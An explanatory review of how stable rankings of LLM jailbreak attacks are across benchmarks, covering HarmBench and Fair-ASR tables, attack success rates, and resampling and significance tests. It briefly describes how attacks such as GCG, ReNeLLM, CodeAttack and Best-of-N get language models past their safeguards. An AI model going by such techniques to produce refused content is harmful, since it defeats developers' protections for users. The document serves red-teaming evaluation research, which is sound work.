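# How stable are rankings of red teaming methods when behaviors and targets are resampled?

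## The results table behind a red teaming ranking

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before an adversary does. With large language models, it mostly means trying to make the model produce text that its developer wants it to refuse, such as working malware or instructions for a weapon. A prompt that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak. People first wrote jailbreaks by hand, but researchers have since automated much of the work, so dozens of competing methods now exist.

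A red teaming benchmark consists of a fixed list of harmful requests and a procedure for running attacks on models and scoring the responses. It usually produces a ranking, either of attacks from most to least successful or of models and defenses from hardest to easiest to break. Researchers cite these rankings as evidence that a new method beats older ones, and developers use them to choose which attacks to test against. How reliable a ranking is depends on the data behind it, which are easiest to explain with a small invented example.

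Suppose a library runs two chatbots and has instructed both never to give away the ending of a mystery novel. Each forbidden request ("name the murderer in novel 1") is a behavior. The target is the chatbot under attack together with any defenses, such as extra training in refusal or a filter that blocks replies containing the murderer's name. An attack is a method that rewrites or repeats the request to make the target comply. The two attacks here are Quiz, which disguises the request as a question for a book club, and Repeat, which keeps sending the same request. A judge, here a short program that searches the reply for the right name, checks whether each attempt worked. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of behaviors on which the judge records a success.

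| Attack | Target | Novel 1 | Novel 2 | Novel 3 | Novel 4 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | Chatbot A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Quiz | Chatbot B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 25% |
| Repeat | Chatbot A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Repeat | Chatbot B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Repeat averages 62.5% over both chatbots and Quiz averages 50%, so Repeat ranks first. The ranking doesn't show that Quiz works much better than Repeat on chatbot A. Repeat also leads by only one success, with five in eight attempts to Quiz's four, so the two would have tied if one of Repeat's successes had been a failure.

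### From verdicts to an order

Real benchmarks produce the same kind of object on a larger scale: an array with one cell for every combination of attack, target and behavior. Write $x_{atb} = 1$ if attack $a$ succeeded against target $t$ on behavior $b$, and 0 otherwise. With $n$ behaviors and $m$ targets, the two averages that lead to a ranking are

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{at} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n} x_{atb}, \qquad S_a = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\mathrm{ASR}_{at}.$$

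Papers usually print a table of each attack's success rate against each target, averaged over behaviors, and rank the attacks by their average across targets. Averaging the same results over behaviors and attacks instead ranks the targets.

The array often has more than three dimensions. Language models commonly choose their words partly at random, so an attack that fails once may succeed on an identical second try, and experimenters who repeat their runs add a dimension for the run. The judge can be a further dimension. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open models with 50 requests and scored the results by three different procedures, which gives 3,600 verdicts, one for every cell of the array. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of prompt security, label each result by its model, attack,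 defense, set of requests and judge, and treat an ASR as a property of that whole combination. Their own experiments cover 11 models, 20 attacks, nine defenses and 100 harmful requests, and produced 166,200 recorded outputs. The array in *PANDAGUARD*, by Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), is among the largest, with 19 attacks, nine defenses and 49 models.

Two published tables are especially useful for studying rankings because both report many attacks on a common set of targets. The older table has broader coverage than the recent one.

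### HarmBench

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) created *HarmBench* to replace the inconsistent evaluations in earlier papers on automated red teaming. They found at least nine different evaluation setups in those papers, which rarely compared overlapping sets of methods, so nobody could say which attack was best. Their benchmark has 510 behaviors, of which 110 come with an image and 400 are purely textual. The textual ones include 200 standard behaviors, which are self-contained requests; 100 contextual behaviors, which refer to an accompanying passage of text; and 100 that ask for copyrighted material. Several of the paper's authors wrote the behaviors by hand after distilling the usage policies of four AI companies, so the list is curated rather than randomly drawn from a larger set of requests.

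The experiments covered 18 attack methods and 33 models. Each target always picked its most probable next word, so its answers were deterministic and the array has no dimension for repeated runs. A language model that the team had fine-tuned as a judge scored all behaviors except the copyright ones, and it agreed with human labels on 93.2% of a validation set. For copyright behaviors, a program searched the outputs for passages of the protected text. This test is much stricter, so ASRs on those behaviors are low.

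The full table for text has 16 columns of attacks, one of which is the plain request. Nineteen targets, all open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters), have an entry in every column. The extract below gives ASRs in percent on the 400 textual behaviors for five strong attacks and six of those targets. GCG appends an optimized string of characters to the request. AutoDAN evolves hand-written jailbreaks. PAIR and TAP use a second language model to rewrite the request, and TAP-Transfer reuses prompts that TAP developed against GPT-4.

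| Target | GCG | TAP-Transfer | AutoDAN | TAP | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 32.5 | 7.8 | 0.5 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Vicuna 7B | 65.5 | 59.8 | 66.0 | 51.0 | 53.5 |
| Qwen 7B Chat | 59.2 | 59.0 | 47.3 | 53.0 | 50.2 |
| Orca 2 7B | 46.0 | 60.3 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 57.3 |
| Zephyr 7B | 69.5 | 69.3 | 75.0 | 66.5 | 58.8 |
| R2D2 | 5.5 | 54.3 | 17.0 | 60.8 | 48.0 |
| Average as published | 54.3 | 48.3 | 52.7 | 45.2 | 40.7 |
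| Average over the 19 complete targets (calculated here) | 54.3 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 51.2 | 45.7 |

The two rows of averages differ because some attacks have no results for some targets. GCG needs a model's parameters, so it has no results for closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude, and its published average covers 19 targets. TAP-Transfer needs no such access, and its published average covers 29 targets, including three versions of Claude on which it succeeded less than 2% of the time. Restricting every attack to the same 19 targets cuts GCG's lead over TAP-Transfer from 6.0 points to 0.7 and moves TAP-Transfer past AutoDAN into second place.

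The targets are models from 2023 and early 2024, so the percentages are outdated as a guide to current models. The table is still useful as a worked example because few others report results for every pairing of so many attacks and targets.

Mazeika and colleagues ranked models and attacks by average ASR, but their main finding was that no attack or defense is uniformly effective. Every attack had a low ASR on at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. This alone would not upset a ranking, since an attack that beat its rivals on every target would come first under any average, even if its ASR was low on some targets. A single ranking is doubtful because the order of the attacks changes from one target to the next. By a count from the full table, AutoDAN has the highest ASR on nine of the 19 complete targets, GCG on eight, and TAP and TAP-Transfer on one each.

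When each of two attacks beats the other on some targets, their overall order depends on how the targets are weighted. In the extract, GCG leads TAP by 23.2 points on Llama 2 7B Chat, but TAP leads by 55.3 on R2D2, a model that Mazeika and colleagues trained specifically to withstand GCG. In a weighted average of these two targets, GCG comes first only if Llama 2 carries more than about 70% of the weight. The data don't determine what the weight should be. A developer whose models resemble Llama 2 has good reason to care about the order with GCG first, while one who trains against GCG has reason to care about the order with TAP first. The plain average over 19 targets is a third choice, which weights every model equally, so Llama 2 counts three times because it is present in three sizes.

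The average over the 19 targets is still meaningful if those targets represent the models a reader cares about, but the reader would have to argue that they do. Hong and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from their own data and recommend reporting results by configuration instead of ranking methods without context.

### Fair-ASR

The recent table comes from *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, August 2026). Fair-ASR is an evaluation protocol for attacks that use only a model's inputs and outputs. It gives every attack the same allowance of responses from the target, because the ranking changes with that allowance. The main experiment ran 11 attacks on five targets with the 200 standard behaviors from HarmBench. Meta's safety classifier LlamaGuard4, the only judge, scored the responses. An attack could draw up to 100 responses for each behavior and stopped at its first success. Three of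 the 11 use a fixed set of five or eight templates and stop when those run out.

The array behind the table therefore has 11 × 5 × 200 = 11,000 outcomes, and the ranking reduces them to 11 averages. Here are seven of the attacks, again in percent:

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
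| CodeAttack | 95.5 | 96.0 | 89.5 | 83.5 | 89.0 | 90.7 |
| CipherChat | 84.5 | 93.5 | 92.0 | 76.5 | 96.0 | 88.5 |
| Best-of-N | 96.0 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 71.0 | 54.5 | 81.3 |
| TAP | 91.5 | 94.5 | 58.0 | 22.5 | 85.0 | 70.3 |
| PAIR | 79.5 | 74.5 | 41.0 | 30.5 | 78.5 | 60.8 |
| AutoDAN | 29.5 | 37.5 | 31.0 | 11.0 | 29.5 | 27.7 |

ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and nests it inside an innocent-looking scenario, has the highest ASR of all 11 attacks on every one of the five targets, so it stays first under any weighting of these models, unlike GCG in HarmBench. Starting just below it, the order of attacks changes from target to target. CodeAttack beats CipherChat on three targets and loses on two, and its average ASR is 2.2 points higher. Best-of-N, which resubmits randomly altered copies of a request, beats TAP by 48.5 points on gpt-oss-120b and loses to it by 30.5 on GPT-4o.

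The HarmBench and Fair-ASR tables both include AutoDAN, TAP and PAIR, and both benchmarks include the same 200 standard behaviors, so their results can be compared directly. In HarmBench's published results for those behaviors, AutoDAN averages 69.2%, TAP 64.4% and PAIR 54.2% across the 19 targets with complete results. In Fair-ASR, TAP scores highest of the three, followed by PAIR and then AutoDAN, which is more than 40 points below TAP.

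I would be wrong to blame the change of targets alone.

The judges, allowances and attack versions also differ. AutoDAN seems particularly sensitive to such details. When He and colleagues used a different language model of similar size to write its prompts, its average rose from 27.7% to 49.0%.

The tables also define success differently. HarmBench's ASR is the share of an attack's test prompts that work, so an attack with several prompts for one behavior can earn a partial success on that behavior. Fair-ASR counts a behavior as a full success if any permitted response passes the judge. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) holds that two ASRs can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities. That condition is easier to meet within one table than between the two.

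### How many behaviors

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), the third benchmark that recurs in this literature, is smaller, with 100 behaviors in ten categories that follow OpenAI's usage policies. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 55 of the behaviors and took the other 45 from earlier collections, including HarmBench's, so the two benchmarks are not independent samples of harmful requests. To choose a judge, they compared six candidates with the majority vote of three human experts on 300 examples. The best candidate matched the majority vote 90.7% of the time, and a simple search for refusal phrases matched it 56.0% of the time. Other researchers submit attacks and defenses to a public leaderboard. The 100 behaviors also provide a second version of the Fair-ASR table, because He and colleagues ran their 11 attacks on them with the same targets and judge.

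Most studies use between 50 and 200 behaviors. Nguyen and colleagues took their 50 requests from AdvBench, a popular older list with so many near-duplicates that Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct behaviors in it. Other lists that Mazeika and colleagues counted had 40, 42, 43, 50, 99 and 100, with outliers at 3 and 390. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) used slightly more than the usual range in a current institutional benchmark, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They tested eight systems with 264 prompts, 24 for each of 11 kinds of hazard, and analyzed 11 attacks.

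These sizes limit how small a difference a table can show. One additional success raises an ASR by two percentage points with 50 behaviors and by half a point with 200. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) are unusual in having checked the number of cases they used in *GuidedBench*. They chose 200, in line with existing work, and repeatedly resampled the cases to see how the uncertainty in an ASR shrinks as the list grows. They report that adding cases brings diminishing returns at 200. They checked how precise each attack's score was, but two attacks with precisely measured scores can still be too close to rank.

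## What it means for a ranking to be stable

A ranking is stable if it would come out much the same when somebody repeated the study with different material. The answer depends on which material changes, and the sentence "attack A beats attack B" leaves that open. In the Fair-ASR table, CodeAttack averages 90.7% and CipherChat 88.5%. A reader who concludes that CodeAttack beats CipherChat could mean any of these:

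- The table claim: CodeAttack succeeded more often on these 200 behaviors against these five targets.
- The new-behaviors claim: CodeAttack would also succeed more often on other harmful requests of the same kind, against the same five targets.
- The new-targets claim: CodeAttack would succeed more often on other requests and against other models too.

The table claim is a matter of arithmetic, since CodeAttack had 907 successes in 1,000 and CipherChat had 885, and future requests can't change those counts. The new-behaviors claim could be false, because a lead of 22 successes might disappear with another 200 requests. The new-targets claim is even less certain. CodeAttack leads by 11 points on Llama 3.1 8B but trails by 7 on GPT-4o, so a different mix of models could easily put CipherChat ahead. Yet anyone who uses the table to pick an attack for testing next year's model is relying on the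 new-targets claim.

### Fixed and random factors

Statisticians call each thing that varies within an experiment a factor. Behaviors and targets are both factors in a red teaming table. A factor is fixed if the units in the study are the only ones of interest, and random if they stand in for a larger set. The same 200 behaviors can be fixed or random depending on the claim being made, so the claim determines which factors a resampling study has to redraw.

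| Claim | Fixed | Random, so redrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Table claim | Behaviors and targets | Nothing |
| New-behaviors claim | Targets | Behaviors |
| New-targets claim | Nothing | Behaviors and targets |

The bootstrap resamples behaviors by drawing 200 from the list of 200 with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others drop out, and then recomputing every attack's average. All attacks have to be scored on the same draw, because a draw with many easy requests raises every attack's score, which should not count as a difference between attacks. For the claim about new targets, one also draws five targets from the five with replacement.

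A little algebra shows why the claims need different amounts of data. Let $d_{tb}$ be attack A's verdict minus attack B's on target $t$ and behavior $b$. Split it into A's overall lead $\delta$, a part peculiar to the target, a part peculiar to the behavior, and a remainder:

$$d_{tb} = \delta + T_t + B_b + R_{tb}.$$

If these parts vary independently, with variances $\sigma_T^2$, $\sigma_B^2$ and $\sigma_R^2$, then the average lead over $n$ behaviors and $m$ targets has the sampling variance

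$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{nm} \;\;\text{(new behaviors)}, \qquad \frac{\sigma_T^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{nm} \;\;\text{(new targets too)}.$$

Adding behaviors shrinks every term except $\sigma_T^2/m$. If A's lead varies between targets with a standard deviation of 7 points, the standard error for the claim about new targets is about 3 points with five targets, even with a million behaviors.

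*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured an effect of this kind on 22 benchmarks for AI agents. Each agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools. The study's reliability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences relevant to the claim. For fixed pairs of model and scaffold, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994. When the study treated the scaffolds as a random sample and ranked the underlying models, reliability fell to between 0.148 and 0.841, depending on the benchmark. Adding infinitely many tasks of the same sort would have raised it by at most 0.097, because most of the uncertainty came from having so few scaffolds.

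Treating a random factor as fixed is an old mistake, known in psycholinguistics as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy after a 1973 paper by Clark. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024), which applies the idea to claims about GPT-4, retells the thought experiment behind it. Two experimenters each pick a few nouns and verbs at random and compare people's responses to them. They get opposite results, both statistically significant, and each announces a finding about nouns and verbs in general. Their tests allowed for variation between people but treated the words as fixed. Psychologists now mostly use mixed-effects models, which combine fixed and random factors in one analysis, according to *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026).

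The correction can be large. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) reanalyzed brain scans of 111 people who looked at 20 faces and three geometric shapes. The standard analysis gave a $z$ score (the size of an effect divided by its uncertainty) of 26 for the amygdala's stronger response to faces than to shapes, and 3.3 for its stronger response to angry faces than to fearful ones. With the pictures as a random factor, the scores were 2.8 and 0.7. The estimated responses hardly changed, but their uncertainty grew because there were only ten angry and ten fearful faces and the amygdala's response varied greatly from face to face.

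Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, did a similar analysis of language models. They used 15 models' answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, taking 100 questions per subject and 100 phrasings of the prompt. When they treated each of the 570,000 combinations of subject, question and phrasing as a separate unit, every model had a clear place in the order. They then averaged each model's answers within a subject and treated subjects as the units, which allows conclusions about new subjects. The average differences between models were exactly the same, but three models could now plausibly hold fourth place. The first analysis therefore tests a table claim, since they conclude that it supports claims about that evaluation set only.

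### If somebody handpicked the behaviors

HarmBench's behaviors are a curated list, so it isn't clear what larger set they represent or why a formula for random samples should apply. This problem isn't limited to red teaming. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of 445 benchmark papers by Bean and colleagues found that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever material was easy to get.

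Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, makes a version of the objection to psychologists, arguing that they have too readily assumed that any set of stimuli is a representative sample. Simonsohn recommends choosing stimuli that rule out rival explanations, for which five to ten can be enough, and then looking at the result for each one. In one reanalyzed study, people judged whether it was acceptable to reveal someone's secret wrongdoing, and on average they found it more acceptable when the wrongdoing was intentional. Nearly half of the 20 scenarios showed no such effect. The biggest effect came from a scenario about a man who cut himself, where respondents may have wanted to get him help. Even a precise average over the 20 scenarios would have hidden these differences. An average in a red teaming table could also hide that an attack's whole lead came from one kind of request, so it is worth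 looking at individual items whatever one thinks of the sampling question.

Westfall and colleagues count stimuli as a random factor if other stimuli could have served the purpose equally well, even though experimenters usually choose them with great care. Their example of a fixed factor is the set of digits in a study of single-digit numbers that uses all ten. By this test, HarmBench's behaviors are random for most purposes, since its creators could have written 200 other standard behaviors without changing what the benchmark was for. A company with a closed list of forbidden requests could treat its list as fixed and resample only the targets.

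In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) makes the assumption explicit by asking readers to imagine that the questions came from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. I don't think imagining a population is enough to show that a benchmark represents the requests attackers make. The assumption does allow a more modest comparison, with the lists that the same people might have written by the same procedure. If a ranking would change between two such lists, it is a poor guide to anything broader.

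The statisticians Cornfield and Tukey described the remaining gap by comparing inference to a bridge that crosses a river by way of an island, in a passage reproduced in *Two spans of the bridge of inference* (2024), a post on a statistics blog. In their example, a geneticist experiments on one race of fruit fly and draws conclusions about the species, or about insects. Statistics covers the span from the data to the island, which is the race of fly in the experiment, and knowledge of the subject has to cover the rest. For a benchmark, the island is the set of behaviors its creators might equally well have written. Getting from there to real misuse requires an argument about what attackers want.

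Researchers can sometimes check whether a ranking holds for the wider population from which a benchmark was drawn. In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) studied a benchmark built from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The benchmark had kept 41,105 of 112,199 eligible entries. Adding the missing entries reversed one of 15 comparisons between models, and that reversal disappeared when Li gave the missing entries the same mix of common and rare items as the original ones. The ranking mostly held up even though the benchmark had left out more than half of the eligible entries.

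Li also gives a formula for benchmarks that leave out whole test items. If a share $W$ of the population is missing, the true difference between two methods is

$$\Delta_{\text{all}} = (1-W)\,\Delta_{\text{kept}} + W\,\Delta_{\text{missing}}.$$

CodeAttack leads CipherChat by 2.2 points on HarmBench's standard behaviors. If, for illustration, those behaviors represent a fifth of the requests that matter, a CipherChat lead of more than 0.55 points on the other four fifths would put it ahead overall. Resampling the 200 behaviors cannot show whether CipherChat has such a lead.

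### What an attack success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* offers a way to state which population a comparison is about. It starts from a hypothetical medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Saying that more patients survived on the new treatment is a description of the trial. Saying that the treatment would help other patients is an inference, and calling it superior is an evaluation, which also depends on side effects and on whether three-year survival is the right thing to measure. Similarly, saying that one attack scored higher in a results table is a description, saying that it would score higher on new behaviors or new targets is an inference, and calling it the better attack is an evaluation.

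In the inferences, the survival rates are estimates of quantities in a patient population, the estimands. An ASR is likewise an estimate, and the paper defines its estimand with a probabilistic threat model, which has three components. One is a criterion $s$ for what really counts as success, as opposed to what the judge happens to accept. Another is a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over the goals an attacker might have, which for present purposes means a distribution over behaviors. The third is the set of conditions, such as the attacker's resources and knowledge of the target. For attack $a$ on target $t$ under those conditions, the estimand is

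$$\alpha_{at} = \Pr_{b \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,a \text{ succeeds against } t \text{ on } b \text{ according to } s\,\big].$$

The quantity defined by $\mathcal{D}$ and $s$ is the estimand of the new-behaviors claim. The benchmark's list of behaviors stands in for $\mathcal{D}$, and the judge stands in for $s$. The new-targets claim also needs a distribution over targets, which the threat model does not contain. Someone has to decide whether that distribution covers, for example, all chatbots on sale or only models with the latest safety training.

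Two ASRs can support a conclusion about attacks if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that it makes sense to compare their estimands. Published red teaming results have violated this condition by comparing one attack's success in a single attempt with another's best of 392 attempts. The second is measurement validity, which means that each ASR accurately measures its own estimand. A judge that makes more mistakes on one target than on another violates this condition, as does a list of behaviors that doesn't match the stated goals.

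One such list has 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, including ten about political activities. According to the paper, one of these ten clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. Other researchers had taken the high success rates in this category as evidence that models failed to enforce the policy.

Significance tests would not have revealed this, because they assess reliability (how much a result varies from sample to sample), and the paper's main concern is validity (whether the result measures the right thing). If somebody wrote 990 more political requests in the same style, bringing the total from ten to 1,000, the standard error would fall to about a tenth, and a ranking of attacks might become very stable. But it would still mostly rank attacks by how well they elicit answers that the policy may allow.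 The resampling studies in the rest of this literature measure reliability, so a good result in them is necessary for a trustworthy ranking but far from sufficient.

### Measures of stability

Each redraw produces a new ranking, and there are several ways to summarize how much the rankings differ. Suppose the library in the invented example has two more attacks, Flatter and Translate, and the original order is Repeat, Quiz, Flatter, Translate. Suppose also that five redraws of the novels give the orders below. A real study would use a thousand redraws or more.

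| Redraw | Order | Reversed pairs | Kendall's tau | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat, Quiz, Flatter, Translate | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Quiz, Repeat, Flatter, Translate | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 3 | Repeat, Quiz, Translate, Flatter | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 4 | Quiz, Repeat, Flatter, Translate | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 5 | Repeat, Flatter, Translate, Quiz | 2 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Average | | 1 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

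Kendall's tau counts pairs. Four methods form six pairs, and tau is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in the opposite order, divided by six. Spearman's rho uses the distance that each method moves. With $k$ methods, no ties, $D$ reversed pairs and a change of $g_i$ places for method $i$,

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{4D}{k(k-1)}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i g_i^2}{k(k^2-1)}.$$

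Both measures equal 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. In redraw 5, Quiz drops two places while Flatter and Translate each rise one, so the squared rank changes add up to 6 and rho is $1 - 36/60 = 0.4$.

The probability that a pair reverses is a more direct measure, and it matches the claim that one attack beats another. Repeat and Quiz change places in two of five redraws, or 40%. Quiz and Flatter, Quiz and Translate, and Flatter and Translate each reverse in 20%, and the other two pairs never do. The average over all six pairs is one sixth. Average tau is always 1 minus twice this average, here 0.67, so it can be high even when the order of the top two methods is close to a coin flip, provided the other pairs keep their order.

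In the example, the leader stays first in 60% of redraws. This share can be low when tau is high, or high when tau is low, especially in long rankings. Fair-ASR has 11 attacks and therefore 55 pairs. If a redraw swapped only the top two, tau would be 0.96 and rho 0.99, although the benchmark would have a new winner. If the winner stayed first but the other ten attacks reversed order, tau would be −0.64. How often the leader changes is more useful to a developer who wants to run only the strongest attack, while tau is more useful to one who wants to drop the weakest half of a test suite.

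Some studies therefore report both. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a knowledge benchmark with 899 items, repeatedly ranked its top ten models on a random half of the items. Average tau with the full ranking was 0.89, and the leader stayed first in 94% of the draws. The paper still warns against ranking models that are less than about two points apart. A stricter measure is how often each method keeps its exact place, which Quiz does in only two of the five redraws. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), the middle four of eight models each kept their exact place in 27% to 48% of redraws. The paper notes that a model can lose its place by moving one position and still be well separated from most others, and that these frequencies are not the probability that a rank is correct.

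Stability also depends on which rankings one compares. The tau values in the table compare each redraw with the original order. *Benchmark^2* (2026) instead defines stability as the average tau between pairs of redraws, and calls values above 0.7 high and values below 0.5 low. For the five redraws above, that average is only 0.40, because two redraws can differ from the original in different ways. The same data would therefore count as moderately stable by the first calculation and unstable by the second. Neither calculation compares the redraws with the true ranking, the order of the estimands, which nobody observes.

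All these numbers reflect only the variation that comes from what was redrawn. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) rescored cybersecurity benchmarks with one standardized procedure and then redrew the questions. On one benchmark, the new ranking remained negatively correlated with the original across the redraws. In 35 cases, a model moved at least three places on a benchmark, and each move kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the redraws. Redrawing the questions only under the old procedure could not have revealed those moves, because every redraw would have used the same scoring.

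## Resampling the behaviors

The results on one list of behaviors are enough to estimate how far a benchmark's ranking would move on new lists, provided that the behaviors resemble independent draws from a larger population. Nobody tests the claim about new behaviors by rerunning the benchmark on hundreds of fresh lists.

### The error in one success rate

Suppose an attack would succeed on a share $\alpha$ of that population. Its verdict on a randomly chosen behavior is then 1 with probability $\alpha$ and 0 otherwise, and a quantity of this kind has variance $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. Averaging $n$ independent verdicts divides the variance by $n$, so the standard error of the ASR is

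$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}}.$$

Analysts substitute the observed ASR for $\alpha$, which is unknown. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors on either side, because a normal distribution has 95% of its mass within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean.

| Behaviors | 95% margin at an ASR of 50% | 95% margin at an ASR of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±5.9 points |
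| 200 | ±6.9 points | ±4.2 points |
| 400 | ±4.9 points | ±2.9 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many behaviors. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) give the example of 75 successes on 150 prompts, where the 95% interval is 41.7% to 58.3%. They expect the real uncertainty to be much larger, because model outputs are partly random and real attackers' prompts may not resemble the benchmark's.

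The formula fails near 0% and 100%. In the Fair-ASR results for Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM succeeds on 198 of 200 behaviors, and the formula gives an interval from 97.6% to an impossible 100.4%. The DeepInception attack fails on all 200 behaviors against gpt-oss-120b, and the formula gives a margin of zero, even though 200 failures don't prove that the attack can never work. The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every value of $\alpha$ under which the observed count would be unsurprising. This gives 96.4% to 99.7% for ReNeLLM and 0% to 1.9% for DeepInception.

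Miller recommends the ordinary formula for evaluations with many questions, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many evaluations are too small for it. They simulated models with known success rates and found that, with 100 questions, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

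The simulated success rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so the results include the extremes where the ordinary formula does worst. For an ASR of 50% on 200 behaviors, the Wilson and ordinary margins differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The Wilson interval is still the safer default because extreme rates are common in current red teaming tables. In Fair-ASR, for example, six of the 11 attacks succeed on more than 90% of behaviors against Llama 3.1 8B.

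### Two attacks on the same behaviors

A ranking depends on differences in success rate between attacks. If attacks A and B had run on separate lists of behaviors, the variance of the difference would be the sum of their variances. With 200 behaviors each and success rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be 9.8 percentage points.

However, benchmarks run all attacks on the same list of behaviors, and many of those behaviors don't separate two attacks. In the library example, Quiz and Repeat both got chatbot A to name the murderer in novel 1, and both failed on novel 4. Their results differed only on novels 2 and 3, where Quiz succeeded and Repeat failed. Behaviors on which exactly one of the two attacks succeeds are called discordant.

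Let $n_A$ be the number of behaviors on which only A succeeds, and $n_B$ the number on which only B does. A's lead and its standard error are

$$\text{lead} = \frac{n_A-n_B}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,n_A+n_B-\frac{(n_A-n_B)^2}{n}\,}.$$

The behaviors on which the attacks agree affect the lead and its standard error only through the total $n$. Adding a thousand behaviors on which both attacks succeed would shrink the lead in percentage points and its standard error by almost the same proportion, so the evidence that A is better would hardly change.

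The McNemar test uses the discordant behaviors alone. If neither attack is better, each discordant behavior is equally likely to favor A or B, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one. When the split is uneven, the exact two-sided version is

$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(n_A,n_B)}\binom{n_A+n_B}{i}\Big/\,2^{\,n_A+n_B}.$$

Quiz won both of its discordant novels, but two coin tosses match half the time, so $p = 0.5$. The smallest split with $p$ below the conventional threshold of 0.05 is six wins to none, which gives $p = 0.03$. An attack therefore has to lead by at least six behaviors, which is 12 percentage points on a list of 50 or three on a list of 200, for the lead to be significant under this test.

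Pairing usually makes a comparison more precise, because behaviors that are hard for one attack to elicit tend to be hard for another. Miller calls the gain "free" because it requires no further runs. But pairing requires knowing which behaviors each attack succeeded on, and published tables of success rates omit this.

Fair-ASR provides an example. Against Llama 3.1 8B, Best-of-N succeeds on 96.0% of the 200 behaviors and TAP on 91.5%, so Best-of-N fails on eight and TAP on 17. Those totals fix the lead at nine behaviors. They don't fix the number of discordant behaviors, which depends on how many of the failures coincide. Here are the exact McNemar results for some of the possibilities, calculated from the published totals:

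| Behaviors on which both fail | Only Best-of-N succeeds | Only TAP succeeds | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 6 | 11 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 13 | 4 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 17 | 8 | 0.11 |

The same two success rates could be strong or fairly weak evidence that Best-of-N is better, depending on how many behaviors both attacks fail on. The difference is significant at the 0.05 level only if TAP also fails on at least four of the eight behaviors that Best-of-N fails on. If the two attacks failed independently, the expected overlap would be less than one behavior. Some behaviors are probably hard for both attacks, which would raise the overlap, but whether it reaches four can't be determined from the totals.

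An unpaired test doesn't solve the problem, because it treats the two sets of verdicts as independent. It gives a p-value of about 0.06 for these totals however the failures overlap. The Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues suggest for when only totals are available makes the same assumption, and gives about a 96% probability that Best-of-N is better.

Totals are enough to compare two methods if the gap is large. PAIR fails on 41 behaviors against the same model, 24 more than TAP. In the least favorable case for TAP, the two methods never fail on the same behavior, so only PAIR fails on 41 behaviors and only TAP fails on 17. Even then, p is about 0.002. The Fair-ASR table therefore supports the claim that TAP beats PAIR on this target, but checking whether Best-of-N beats TAP requires the verdicts for each behavior.

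Releasing those verdicts would be easy, because one target's results in Fair-ASR would fit in a table of ones and zeros with 200 rows and 11 columns, without any harmful text. Nguyen and colleagues recommend going further and reporting records of individual attempts, which would also show how often an attack failed before it succeeded.

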